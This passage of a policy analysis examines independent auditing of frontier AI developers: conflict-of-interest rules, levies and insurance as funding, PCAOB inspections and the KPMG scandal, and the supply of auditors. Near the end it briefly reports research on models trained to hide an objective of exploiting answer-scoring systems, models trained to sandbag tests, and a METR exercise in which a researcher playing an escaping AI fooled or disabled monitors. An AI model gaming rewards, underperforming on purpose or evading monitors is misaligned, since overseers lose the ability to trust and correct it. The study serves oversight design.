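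Brundage and colleagues go further than any of these laws and standards. They would keep auditing strictly separate from consulting, limit how much an audit firm earns from one client, and publish a register of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. The table compares the four fullest sets of rules. "General test" means that AB 1405 bars the tie only if it would reasonably be expected to impair independence or objectivity.

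| Tie | FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | AB 1405 | Anthropic's framework | Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fee that depends on the result | Banned | General test | Not named | Banned |
| Auditor's shares in the developer | Banned | General test | Banned | No direct stake |
| Other services | Not named | No auditing of own work; otherwise general test | Not named | Kept separate from audits |
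| Staff shares | Disclosed as a conflict | General test | Disclosed; no major conflicts | Banned for lead auditors; others disclose |
| Job moves | Disclosed as a conflict | 12-month rule; no job talks during the audit | Possible cooling-off period | Cooling-off period, with exceptions |
| Donors with stakes | Not named | General test | Funding disclosed | Disclosed |
| Free access or credits | Not named | General test | Not named | Not named |
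| Audit fee | Allowed | Allowed if reasonable | Allowed; pooled funding suggested | Allowed for now, without heavy dependence |

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent annual audits, but auditors need no license or registration, so no official will look at an auditor's finances before it starts work.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley list

American law is more specific about financial auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, lists eight kinds of service that an accounting firm may not sell to a public company it audits, and the audit regulator can add more. The firm may sell other services, such as tax advice, if the company's audit committee approves them in advance. Several of the banned services have close counterparts in frontier AI:

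| Service that Sarbanes-Oxley bars | Counterpart for an AI auditor |
|---|---|
| Designing financial information systems | Building safeguards or monitoring tools |
| Running the company's internal audit | Running the developer's internal safety tests |
| Performing management functions | Deciding whether to release a model |
| Legal or expert services unrelated to the audit | Defending the developer in court or before legislators |

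A list like this gives auditors clearer guidance than AB 1405's general test, though regulators would have to update it as the work changes. It also helps with a problem in the FRONTIER Act, which has an IVO recommend corrective actions and later judge whether the developer's response is adequate. An IVO can still judge a repair objectively after reporting that a safeguard lets through too many dangerous requests, but if it designs the new safeguard, it will be judging its own work.

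Sarbanes-Oxley also has a cooling-off rule. An accounting firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or top financial officers worked for the firm, and took part in the company's audit, within the preceding year. The rule covers only a few senior jobs, so most of the firm's staff can move to the company freely. The Act also does not stop the company from paying for its own audit.

### How much income may come from one client?

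If developers pay their auditors, a government can at least limit how much an auditor depends on any one developer. Brundage and colleagues report that other professions usually consider a firm's independence threatened when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its annual fees. They suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few developers.

An auditor with n equal clients and no other income gets 1/n of its revenue from each. Five clients provide 20 percent each, so the auditor would break either limit even if it served every large developer in a market of five. If the cap is c and the audit fee is F, the auditor needs a total income of at least F ÷ c. For a $10 million audit, the figures are:

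| Cap | Total income needed | Income needed besides this fee | Income needed outside frontier auditing, with five $10 million clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $190 million | $150 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $90 million | $50 million |
| 15% | $67 million | $57 million | $17 million |
| 20% | $50 million | $40 million | None |

A 5 percent cap would exclude any auditor that did only frontier work. It would favor large accounting, consulting and testing firms, which have plenty of other income but may know less about frontier models. Those firms are also more likely to sell other services to developers. A strict cap on dependence could therefore increase conflicts of interest from those services unless the law limited them too.

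A low share of revenue doesn't guarantee independence either. Enron provided less than 1 percent of Arthur Andersen's worldwide revenue, so it would have fallen below every cap in the table. But Enron was very important to Andersen's Houston office and the partners who managed the account. A cap should therefore also cover the lead auditor's pay. If a partner's bonus depends on keeping one developer, the firm's thousands of other clients do little to make that partner independent.

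A government could start with a high cap on the share of income a small auditor may earn from one developer, and lower it as the market grows. New firms might be allowed up to 40 percent in their first two years, and 20 percent after five. The cap should also count money that passes through another firm. Otherwise, a specialist could earn nearly all its income from one developer by working as a subcontractor to a large accounting firm.

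### What strict rules cost

The people who best understand a developer's systems are often those who helped build them. Suppose 20 people could lead the audit of developer A. Eight own shares in A, four left the company within the past year, and two are in both groups. Excluding everyone with either tie removes 10 people (8 + 4 − 2), half the pool. Extending the cooling-off period from one year to two would remove more.

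Selling the shares is the obvious remedy, but many frontier developers are private, and Brundage and colleagues note that former employees may find it hard to sell quickly. A government could let them sign a binding agreement to sell at the first opportunity, but until they sold, they would still gain if the company did well. An agreement to give any gains to charity would remove most of the personal incentive, but few people would accept it if the shares were most of their wealth.

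Cooling-off periods after an audit also make it more expensive to hire auditors. Suppose an engineer at an audit firm has a 20 percent chance each year of getting an offer from the developer she audits, and the new job would pay $600,000 a year more. Making her wait 12 months costs her an expected 0.2 × $600,000, or $120,000. The audit firm might have to raise her pay by about that much to compensate. The cost would be lower if she could move to another developer right away, but if she had audited several, there might be no other developer she could join right away.

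The rules are worth keeping despite these drawbacks. California could restore the waiting period for lead auditors, who have the most influence over the report, and let junior staff move freely. This would make it harder for a developer to reward the person who signed a favorable report, and most of the audit firm's recruits would not face a delay.

Waivers can let excluded experts work on an audit in a limited role. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring a developer's recent employees as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, while someone without such ties leads the audit. A former engineer could explain how a monitoring system works and help test it, but would not decide whether it was adequate. The lead auditor might still lead in name only, while the expert does the real work. Brundage and colleagues also suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which gives them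 a reason to check what the expert tells them.

In a small field, an agency might grant so many waivers that they became routine. Publishing each waiver with its reason would let outsiders see whether the agency had looked for another auditor. The agency should also refuse waivers for result-based fees and for shares held by the lead auditor, because an auditor doesn't need either to do the work. Waivers for past jobs are easier to justify, because auditors often gained their expertise in those jobs.

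### A levy on developers

With pooled funding, developers can pay a levy instead of paying their auditors directly. If the year's budget for audits is B, each developer can pay according to its share of the industry's revenue:

developer's payment = B × (its revenue ÷ the revenue of all covered developers)

A levy can use spending on AI development instead. Suppose that the budget is $60 million and the industry has four developers, one of which is a research company with no revenue yet:

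| Developer | Revenue | Levy based on revenue | AI development spending | Levy based on spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30 billion | $30 million | $40 billion | $20 million |
| B | $20 billion | $20 million | $30 billion | $15 million |
| C | $10 billion | $10 million | $30 billion | $15 million |
| D | None | None | $20 billion | $10 million |

Spending seems the better basis, because D may train models as dangerous as A's without selling anything. But companies may disagree about which spending counts. A developer that also runs a search engine could try to classify part of its computing costs as ordinary business. Revenue from AI is also hard to separate when a company sells AI as part of a larger product. A formula could give equal weight to spending and revenue.

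The levy in this example is 0.1 percent of the industry's revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of auditing.

Under either formula, a harsh report on A does not change what A pays. But the levy does little to make the auditor independent if A still picks it. The auditor would have to please A to be paid from the fund again next year, so r, the added risk of losing the client after a harsh report, stays as high as before. Gujarat's central pool was combined with random assignment, which removed that risk. If developers still chose their auditors, pooled funding would mainly stop them from bargaining over price.

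Sharing costs also changes how developers behave during an audit. Suppose C's records are so disorganized that auditing it costs an extra $6 million. Under the revenue formula, C pays a sixth of this, or $1 million, and A and B pay the other $5 million. C therefore has little financial reason to tidy its records, and its rivals may fairly complain. But C would also save little by pressing for a shorter audit. The agency could charge a developer directly for delays it caused and share all other costs.

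The fund also needs a reserve because it has so few contributors. If A went bankrupt, half the revenue-based levy would disappear. To keep the budget at $60 million, B's payment would rise from $20 million to $40 million and C's from $10 million to $20 million. A reserve equal to a year's budget would give the agency time to adjust.

A pool doesn't make auditors independent of the industry as a whole. Anthropic proposes funding that would keep evaluators "financially independent of any given developer", which is a narrower aim. All developers could still lobby for a smaller budget, which would shorten everyone's audits. Setting the budget for several years at a time would limit this pressure. American public companies already fund the regulator that oversees their auditors through a levy roughly proportional to their market value, though this has not protected the regulator from hostile politicians.

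Neither California's laws nor the FRONTIER Act would create a fund to pay auditors. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress toward alternatives to direct payment by the end of 2026, before the industry grew used to the current system. Congress could start by extending the FRONTIER Act's registration fees to pay for audits.

### Taxpayers and donors

If the state pays for audits from general taxation, auditors don't depend on developers for their fees. A large government can afford this. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does research as well as testing, has about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay to examine some of the world's richest companies. The state could recover the money later through a levy on developers, which would let audits begin before it had decided how to calculate the levy.

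Public funding exposes auditors to politics instead. Legislators who dislike AI regulation can leave the law in place and cut the budget. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, for example, dropped the licensing authority's funding from the July bill but kept the license. A government that wants its own AI companies to lead the world may also be reluctant to fund audits that could reflect badly on them. Multi-year appropriations would help, since a cut in one year's budget could not end an audit halfway through.

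Donors already pay for much of the work. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, less than the fee for the single audit in the revenue-cap example. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the funding of independent assessors brittle and warns that small organizations could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. A nonprofit that loses its main donor may have to choose between closing and accepting a developer's money.

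Donors can influence what auditors find important, in ways that help or hurt developers. A foundation that fears an AI catastrophe may prefer to fund auditors who report alarming results. Other donors have an interest in a particular design for the auditing system. Fathom, which campaigns for IVOs, and the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, have both given money to AVERI. People from both organizations also contributed to the paper by Brundage and colleagues, though it does not recommend any one way of paying auditors. Publishing the names of large donors lets readers judge such ties.

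Donations suit research into audit methods and training for new auditors, but they are a poor way to fund compulsory audits because the legal duty would continue after the donors lost interest.

### Customers and insurers as paymasters

Businesses that buy AI models could also pay for audits. A bank or hospital that depends on a model wants to know whether it works and has no reason to reward a lenient auditor. But it may care little about dangers to other people. A hospital might pay to learn how often a model misreads scans, but not whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Customers can therefore fund only part of what a frontier audit should cover.

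An insurer cares about harm to outsiders if it has to pay for that harm. After the Enron scandal, Joshua Ronen, an accounting professor at New York University, proposed financial statement insurance. A company would buy a policy that compensated investors for losses from false accounts. The insurer would choose and pay the auditor, who would then work for a firm that loses money when the accounts are wrong. The company would publish its coverage and premium, so investors could treat a high premium as a warning.

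Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies similar reasoning to AI in his July 2026 essay for AI Frontiers. Under his plan for compulsory liability insurance, the insurer could examine the developer itself or hire an independent evaluator, and it could refuse to continue coverage until the developer fixed a problem. A major new training run, or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. Officials would only need to set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, not judge which models were safe.

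Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-testing organization. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil argues that the arrangement still works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it could hurt. A frontier AI model, however, may attack a company that never bought it. Weil prefers the example of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate how well cars prevent crashes.

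An insurer might want a strict auditor because overlooked flaws would cost it money. Suppose it covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and a hidden flaw raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 to 3 percent. The flaw adds 0.02 × $1 billion, or $20 million a year, to the insurer's expected costs, so an audit that would reveal it is worth paying $5 million for.

The same calculation shows the limits of insurance. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. Society's expected loss is $1 billion a year. But the insurer covers only $1 billion of the damage, so its expected loss is $1 million a year. It would not pay $5 million to investigate this risk, even though the investigation would be worth far more than that to everyone else.

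Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and he wants the government to monitor the risks that insurers ignore. He also suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the damage if one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. Federal support for catastrophic losses would give insurers no more reason to look for extreme risks. Weil's best reply is that many precautions, such as secure testing environments and close monitoring of agents, reduce both ordinary and extreme risks.

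Insurers may also fail to investigate the risks they do cover. CSIS reports that insurers cannot see which AI models their customers run or whether customers have the safeguards they promised. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. Lawfare treats that history as a warning against expecting liability to make AI much safer. Instead of investigating, an insurer can protect itself more cheaply by excluding dangerous activities, capping payouts or charging everyone more. A law that required insurance would have to restrict exclusions, or a developer could buy a policy that covered almost nothing.

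Insurers would still need to win customers, because developers would choose their own insurer. If serious losses are rare, an insurer could attract developers with low premiums and light inspections and earn profits for years before a large claim arrived, by which time its managers might have left. Requiring insurers to hold more capital would make them bear more of the eventual loss, though it would also raise premiums.

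Insurers want accurate information, but they may not want the public to have it. A report that exposes a weak safeguard helps the insurer set its premium, but after an accident the victims' lawyers could use it against the developer, and the insurer would pay the damages. In a post on the Institute for Law and AI site, an employee of the AI Underwriting Company asks whether insurers will spread good safety practices or merely use legal maneuvers to shield their customers from liability, and whether outside verification will become a box-ticking exercise. A government that let insurers choose auditors should therefore require the auditor to send its full report to the regulator as well as to the insurer.

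A government could also combine insurance with a levy. Insurers would choose and pay auditors to examine the losses they cover, and a common fund would pay separately assigned auditors to examine risks too large to insure. The two audits would overlap, since the same monitoring system may prevent both a minor breach and a catastrophe. Sharing test results would save money, but the auditors should reach their conclusions separately so that an insurer's narrower interests do not determine what counts as safe.

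## How a regulator can tell whether an audit was good

Cutting an auditor's financial ties to a developer removes one reason for leniency, but a regulator must still find out whether the auditor's reports are accurate. It needs a way to measure accuracy to license auditors, rate them for a lottery and remove the bad ones. Auditors also need to believe that the measure works, because they have an incentive to be lenient when they expect nobody to notice.

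### Why a clean record proves little

Serious failures are too rare for a regulator to judge an auditor by whether developers suffer them after the auditor has called them safe. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance of a catastrophic failure each year, independently of other years. The chance of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. An auditor with only this client would probably end the decade with a clean record, even if its audits were poor.

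Now suppose a strict auditor would have halved the risk to 1 percent a year, giving about a 90 percent chance of a clean decade. If a regulator starts out thinking an auditor is equally likely to be strict or lenient, ten clean years should raise its confidence that the auditor is strict from 50 percent to only about 53 percent (0.904 ÷ (0.904 + 0.817)).

A catastrophe is not much better as evidence of an audit's quality. If the regulator removed every auditor whose client had a catastrophe, over ten years it would remove 18 percent of the lenient auditors and 10 percent of the strict ones. The regulator therefore has to measure something that happens more often than catastrophes.

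| Method | What it can detect | Main cost | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting audit files | Skipped tests, conclusions without evidence | Skilled inspectors | Tidy the files, or learn which ones inspectors will read |
| Having a second auditor repeat the work | False or careless measurements | Part or all of another audit | Change the model between audits, or collude |
| Planting known flaws | Failure to find a real problem | Building realistic flaws and keeping them secret | Recognize the test and try harder than usual |
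| Having experts grade published reasoning | Weak arguments, ignored evidence | Experts' time | Write persuasively, or redact the weak parts |
| Comparing reports with later incidents | Missed warnings, false reassurance | Reliable incident reports | Hide incidents, or warn about everything |

### Inspecting audit files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has the longest American record of inspecting auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created it in 2002 to supervise the firms that audit public companies. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years.

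In 2025 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) reviewed 64 audits by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms. Inspectors picked 48 because they looked risky and 12 at random, and a special team picked four to study new problems, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026). They read only part of each audit, usually the hardest part. Eight audits, or 13 percent, had a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means KPMG signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

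An auditor's opinion may still be right when inspectors find a deficiency in the audit. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the client's public statements, but have no direct access to the client's managers or books. None of the eight deficiencies led to a corrected opinion. Inspection therefore tests whether the auditor did enough work to justify its conclusion. This suits frontier AI because inspectors can judge this within months, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

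The 13 percent figure doesn't show what share of all KPMG's audits were deficient, because most of the sample was chosen for risk. All eight deficient audits came from that group, and none came from the 12 audits chosen at random. But if a tenth of all KPMG's audits were deficient, a random sample of 12 would contain none of them 28 percent of the time. A regulator should choose audits by risk to find problems, but it needs a larger random sample to compare auditors.

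The board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on what is difficult about each client. He said that reviewing the inventory in an audit of Coca-Cola "would mean nothing", because the difficult subject there is income tax (Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*). For an AI developer, inspectors might concentrate on why the auditor accepted that agents could not evade monitoring. It is still useful for inspectors to choose some of what they review at random, because auditors could otherwise neglect whatever inspectors never read.

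Inspection is expensive. The board's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, according to the Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents audit firms. The board inspected 930 audits in 2024. At that pace, the budget comes to about $390,000 per audit, although it also covers writing standards and disciplining auditors. An AI regulator would have far fewer audits to inspect but would need staff with rarer skills.

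Christina Ho, a member of the PCAOB's board until January 2026, argues in a Cato Institute article that its inspections measure the wrong thing, because inspectors penalize missing paperwork even when the auditor reached the right answer. She adds that companies now correct their published accounts less often than they did a decade ago, even though deficiency rates rose. She wants the board to examine each firm's quality control system and inspect fewer audits if the system works. *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (Starling Insights, 2026) reports that the board is considering a similar approach.

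Her criticism matters for AI because a checklist could reward auditors for documenting easy tests. But she can compare inspection results with corrected accounts, and frontier AI has no similar outcomes to compare them with. Fewer inspections would also save little, because an auditor might have only one or two clients.

### The disputed results of August 2026

On August 13, 2026, the board published its 2025 results for the six largest firms. The table shows the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

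| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

George Kramer, a lawyer at the board for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 percent. He puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 20 to 8 percent at 1 in 14,000, a figure that the AI model Claude calculated and he checked. But inspectors choose most audits by risk and change the mix each year, so a different selection could account for part of the fall.

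Kramer suspects that the board, or the SEC, which oversees it, removed findings that inspectors had proposed. All four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 two were dated May 21, PwC's was dated June 12 and EY's was dated July 22. The later dates might mean that PwC and EY had contested their results. The law keeps such challenges secret, and Kramer admits that he is speculating.

Some evidence suggests that the improvement is real. EY attributes its better results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* reports that the board's acting chair had already announced better preliminary results for the six firms in 2025, before the new board took office. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved sharply, which is hard to explain if the board was favoring only the Big Four. In October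 a staff report found continued improvement across a broad range of firms (Bramwell, 2026, in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*), but it came from the board whose inspections are in dispute.

As a rough comparison, the Canadian Public Accountability Board found significant problems in 23 percent of the audit files it inspected in 2025, almost the same as the year before (CPAB, 2026). Its sample includes smaller firms, so the difference proves little.

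The Big Four's deficiency rate rose from 12 percent in 2020 to 26 percent in 2022, then fell. Auditors may have become worse and then much better, or inspectors may have become stricter and then more lenient. The published rates don't show which of these happened.

An AI regulator could avoid this uncertainty by keeping a set of old audit files that experts have graded. Each year it would disguise some of them and mix them into the inspectors' work. If inspectors found ten deficiencies in a set of files one year and four in the same set the next, the difference would be due to a change in the inspectors rather than the auditors. Inspectors might recognize a famous case, so the regulator would have to add new files regularly.

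### Political pressure on the inspectors

The dispute arose because the board had lost much of its political protection. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC later replaced all but one of the board's members, by Kramer's count, and cut the board's budget by 9.4 percent. Allison Henry, who works for an accountants' association, says the replacements were the third change of leadership in less than ten years (Bloomberg Government's *US Audit Board Needs Structural Reform, Insulation From Politics* (2026)).

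Enforcement against auditors also fell in 2025, when the board and the SEC began 39 cases, a third fewer than in 2024, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026). The board brought 84 percent of its cases before its chair, Erica Williams, resigned on July 22.

After the change, the law firm King & Spalding told audit firms in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) that there had "never been a better time" to contest findings. An audit firm has 30 days to object to a draft report, and the PCAOB can change any finding. The audit firm can then ask the SEC to review the final version. King & Spalding also suggests asking the SEC to order the removal of any sign of a deleted finding, so that clients do not ask about it.

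Auditors need a way to appeal, because inspectors make mistakes. But if appeals are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator corrected a mistake or did the auditor a favor. An AI regulator could publish how many findings each auditor contested, how many the regulator withdrew and why, leaving out technical secrets. The FRONTIER Act would put supervision under a single official appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, so its inspectors could be even more exposed to politics than the accounting board's.

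### When KPMG obtained the inspection lists

Inspections also lose much of their value if auditors know what inspectors will read. After poor inspection results in the mid-2010s, KPMG hired staff from the board. These hires obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff reviewed and altered the files for some of those audits so that inspectors wouldn't find problems. KPMG admitted the facts in a 2019 settlement with the SEC and paid $50 million.

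The SEC also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams, which partly covered professional ethics and integrity. Some had lowered the pass mark by editing a web link, and sometimes passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. An unsupervised written test would therefore be a weak basis for an AI auditor's license.

In a small AI market, auditors might know that the regulator will inspect every audit, so they would gain nothing by stealing a list of the clients whose audits it plans to inspect. They could still benefit from knowing which parts of each audit it will read. The regulator could choose those parts by lottery after the auditor has closed the file. It could also require the auditor, on the day it signs the report, to submit a digital fingerprint of the file, which is a short code computed from the contents. If anyone edited the file later,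 it would no longer match the code, so the regulator could detect the change without the fingerprint revealing the developer's secrets.

These precautions would not stop an auditor from inventing evidence before it signs. To catch that, someone has to repeat the work.

### Repeating the auditor's work

Back-checks exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow similar checks on AI audits by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". The Under Secretary could also see the original auditor's unredacted report and supporting materials on request.

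Repeating part of an audit works best when that part is a measurement. Suppose an auditor reports that 2 percent of dangerous requests get past a safeguard. A second auditor tries 500 similar requests, and 25 get through. If the first figure were right, about 10 should have got through, and chance would rarely produce more than 16 or 17, so the regulator would have good reason to investigate. Cheap back-checks can be too small to be useful. With only 50 requests, the expected number would be one, so two or three getting through would prove almost nothing.

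The second auditor would need the version of the system that the first one tested, but the bill's five-year record-keeping rule does not expressly cover a working copy. The Under Secretary could close this gap by rule, though storing old systems costs money and gives thieves another target.

When a second auditor disagrees with the first, the regulator has to decide which one was wrong, and it should not assume the second is better just because it came later. Testing auditors with planted flaws avoids this problem because the examiner already knows the right answer.

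### Planted flaws and blind exercises

AI researchers have run exercises that could become a test of auditors' competence. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim: exploiting flaws in the automated systems that score models' answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three found it. The team that failed could not see the model's internal workings or training data.

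A licensing exam along these lines would have to give every candidate the same access, or the results would partly reflect access instead of skill. It would also have to allow for the limits of current methods. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute trained some models to underperform deliberately on tests, and a team of experts could not reliably distinguish them from ordinary models. Missing a flaw that nobody can find doesn't show that a candidate is incompetent, but confidently reporting that no flaw exists shows poor judgment.

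The number of planted flaws matters as well. Suppose a good auditor misses 10 percent of them and a poor one misses 30 percent, independently each time:

| Test | Good auditors who pass | Poor auditors who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 flaws, at most 1 miss allowed | 92% | 53% |
| 20 flaws, at most 3 misses allowed | 87% | 11% |

About half of the poor auditors would pass the short test and get a license. The long test is much better, but building 20 realistic flaws takes skilled work, and the examiner must replace them once candidates start sharing answers. Some flaws could take less work to make. For instance, an examiner could give candidates records from an imaginary developer showing that one model ran for a week without monitoring. This would test the procedural side of auditing, which exercises with altered models leave out.

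An auditor that passes a test it knows about has shown that it can find flaws, but it may still not report one at a client it wants to keep. To test honesty, the regulator would have to plant flaws in a real audit without the auditor's knowledge. For example, a few people at the developer could add a false record to its monitoring logs, and the regulator would check whether the auditor reported it, though the developer might warn a friendly auditor. A planted flaw must never make a live system less safe, so covert tests should use records or isolated copies of a model.

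### Grading the reasoning

Planting a flaw cannot test whether an auditor was right to call a safety framework adequate, but experts can at least judge the auditor's argument. They can check whether the auditor considered evidence against its conclusion, explained what it could not see and drew conclusions that followed from its tests. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports contain enough reasoning for another specialist to make these checks, and the ratings that Anthropic proposes would depend partly on such judgments.

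Grading audit reports takes fairly little expert time. If five developers each had two reports a year, and two experts each spent a week on every report, the work would take 20 expert-weeks a year. The experts should work separately and not know which auditor wrote the report, though in a small field they might guess. Many would work for rival auditors or for developers, so the regulator would have to check them for conflicts of interest too.

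An expert cannot tell from a report whether the auditor ran the tests it describes, so grading should supplement inspections and back-checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, independent experts would also see only the redacted copies that developers publish, because the Act would exempt assessment reports from public-records requests to the Under Secretary. Official graders with security clearance could read the full text.

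### Comparing reports with later incidents

Later events can reveal a bad audit, but hindsight can also make a reasonable one look careless. *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws* recounts that a 2025 report by members of the U.S. Senate sharply criticized KPMG's role in the bank failures of 2023. A bank with accurate accounts can still fail because its depositors panic, and an AI developer may suffer an attack that no competent auditor could have foreseen. The regulator should judge an audit by what the auditor knew or could have discovered when it signed.

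Smaller incidents provide more evidence than catastrophes. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model or theft of its weights, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. If a strict auditor's client averaged one such incident a year and a lenient auditor's client averaged two, the expected totals after five years would be five and ten. That difference would justify a closer look, though the second developer might have done more dangerous work or been better at detecting incidents.

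Judging auditors by incident counts would give them a reason to prefer clients that detect or report little. A regulator could reduce this problem by scoring auditors on forecasts instead, such as the chance that outside researchers will defeat a named safeguard within six months. Each score would be the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If the researchers succeed, an auditor that said 60 percent scores 0.16 and one that said 10 percent scores 0.81. Over dozens of forecasts, an auditor that warned about everything would score badly too. The forecasts would have to concern events that outsiders can observe, so that neither the developer nor its auditor could improve the score by staying silent.

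## Whether there are enough qualified auditors

Checking auditors' work takes experts, and most of them would come from the same small group that could do the audits. In late 2026 that group can probably examine a few developers closely, but it is probably too small to examine every large developer continuously and also check the auditors' work.

### How many developers need an auditor

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* counted seven companies with frontier models in May 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Laws define the group differently, by computing power, revenue and spending. Companies seldom disclose how much computing power they used, so the ranges below are rough estimates.

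| Law, bill or promise | Developers covered | Audits or reports a year |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (voluntary) | 6 signatories | Not fixed |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessments | 4–8 | 8–16 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audits | 6–12 | 6–12 |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | None | None |

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly count as very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. Whether xAI, Microsoft and Amazon would count depends on how much computing power they have used to train a single model, and on which affiliates' revenue and spending the government includes. Mistral and DeepSeek probably spend too little to count. The estimate for Illinois assumes a revenue threshold of about $500 million a year, because the June draft of the federal bill used that figure and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*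 finds that the draft's definitions largely match those in state law. The July bill would override the Illinois audits, so they would not add to the federal ones.

The Accord creates the most immediate demand. Its six signatories have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, so they are all looking for auditors at the same time.

### What one deep audit takes

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one of the broadest assessments so far, covering capabilities, motives and safeguards. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. It drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and reports of past incidents. One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, playing an AI model that wanted to escape monitoring. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with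 modest effort, but the monitors would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a later METR study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took a few months.

The teams that METR has at Anthropic and Apollo has at OpenAI contain six people each. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits could need up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat. Because an IVO must report at least every six months, its team would be more or less permanent. If each very large developer needs six to 12 people, and each compliance audit takes one or two person-years, the FRONTIER Act would require:

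| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| IVO staff | 4 × 6 = 24 | 8 × 12 = 96 |
| Compliance auditors | 6 × 1 = 6 | 12 × 2 = 24 |
| Total | 30 | 120 |

Developers can easily afford a team of auditors. If an auditor costs $500,000 a year, including overheads, a team of 12 would cost $6 million. That is less than 0.2 percent of the $3.3 billion a year that a developer must spend on AI to count as very large.

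Computing costs are harder to estimate because they depend on how many tests the auditors run and how long each one takes. Price may matter less than access, since an auditor can rent ordinary computers from many companies, but only the developer can let it run an unreleased model.

Secure access also limits how many developers an audit body can serve. Auditors may have to work in the developer's offices, on its hardware, and follow its rules on taking notes. An expert who knows one developer's secrets cannot easily start work at a rival the next week. A body with 12 experts may therefore be able to serve two developers at once, but not six for a few weeks each.

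### Who could do the work

METR had about 30 staff in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and 35 in August, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report. If METR put a team of six in each of the Accord's six signatories, it would need 36 people, more than it had in August.

METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, SecureBio and Goodfire would have 175 people in total if each were the size of METR. Many of these people do research or run the organization. If between a quarter and a half could work on audits, about 45 to 90 auditors would be available, and 30 to 120 would be needed. These figures are too rough to prove a shortage, but they suggest there would be few people to spare for back-checks, or to replace staff who leave and experts excluded by conflict-of-interest rules. The figures leave out Accenture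 and the accounting firms, which have far more staff but less experience with frontier models.

Some of the best-known organizations may not want to become licensed auditors. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an older statement in which METR said that its top priority was the science of evaluations and that it did not need to be an auditor to succeed. METR has since moved much closer to auditing, but a license would bring fixed deadlines and government supervision. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage explains that his institute mainly wants to make audits possible rather than carry them out.

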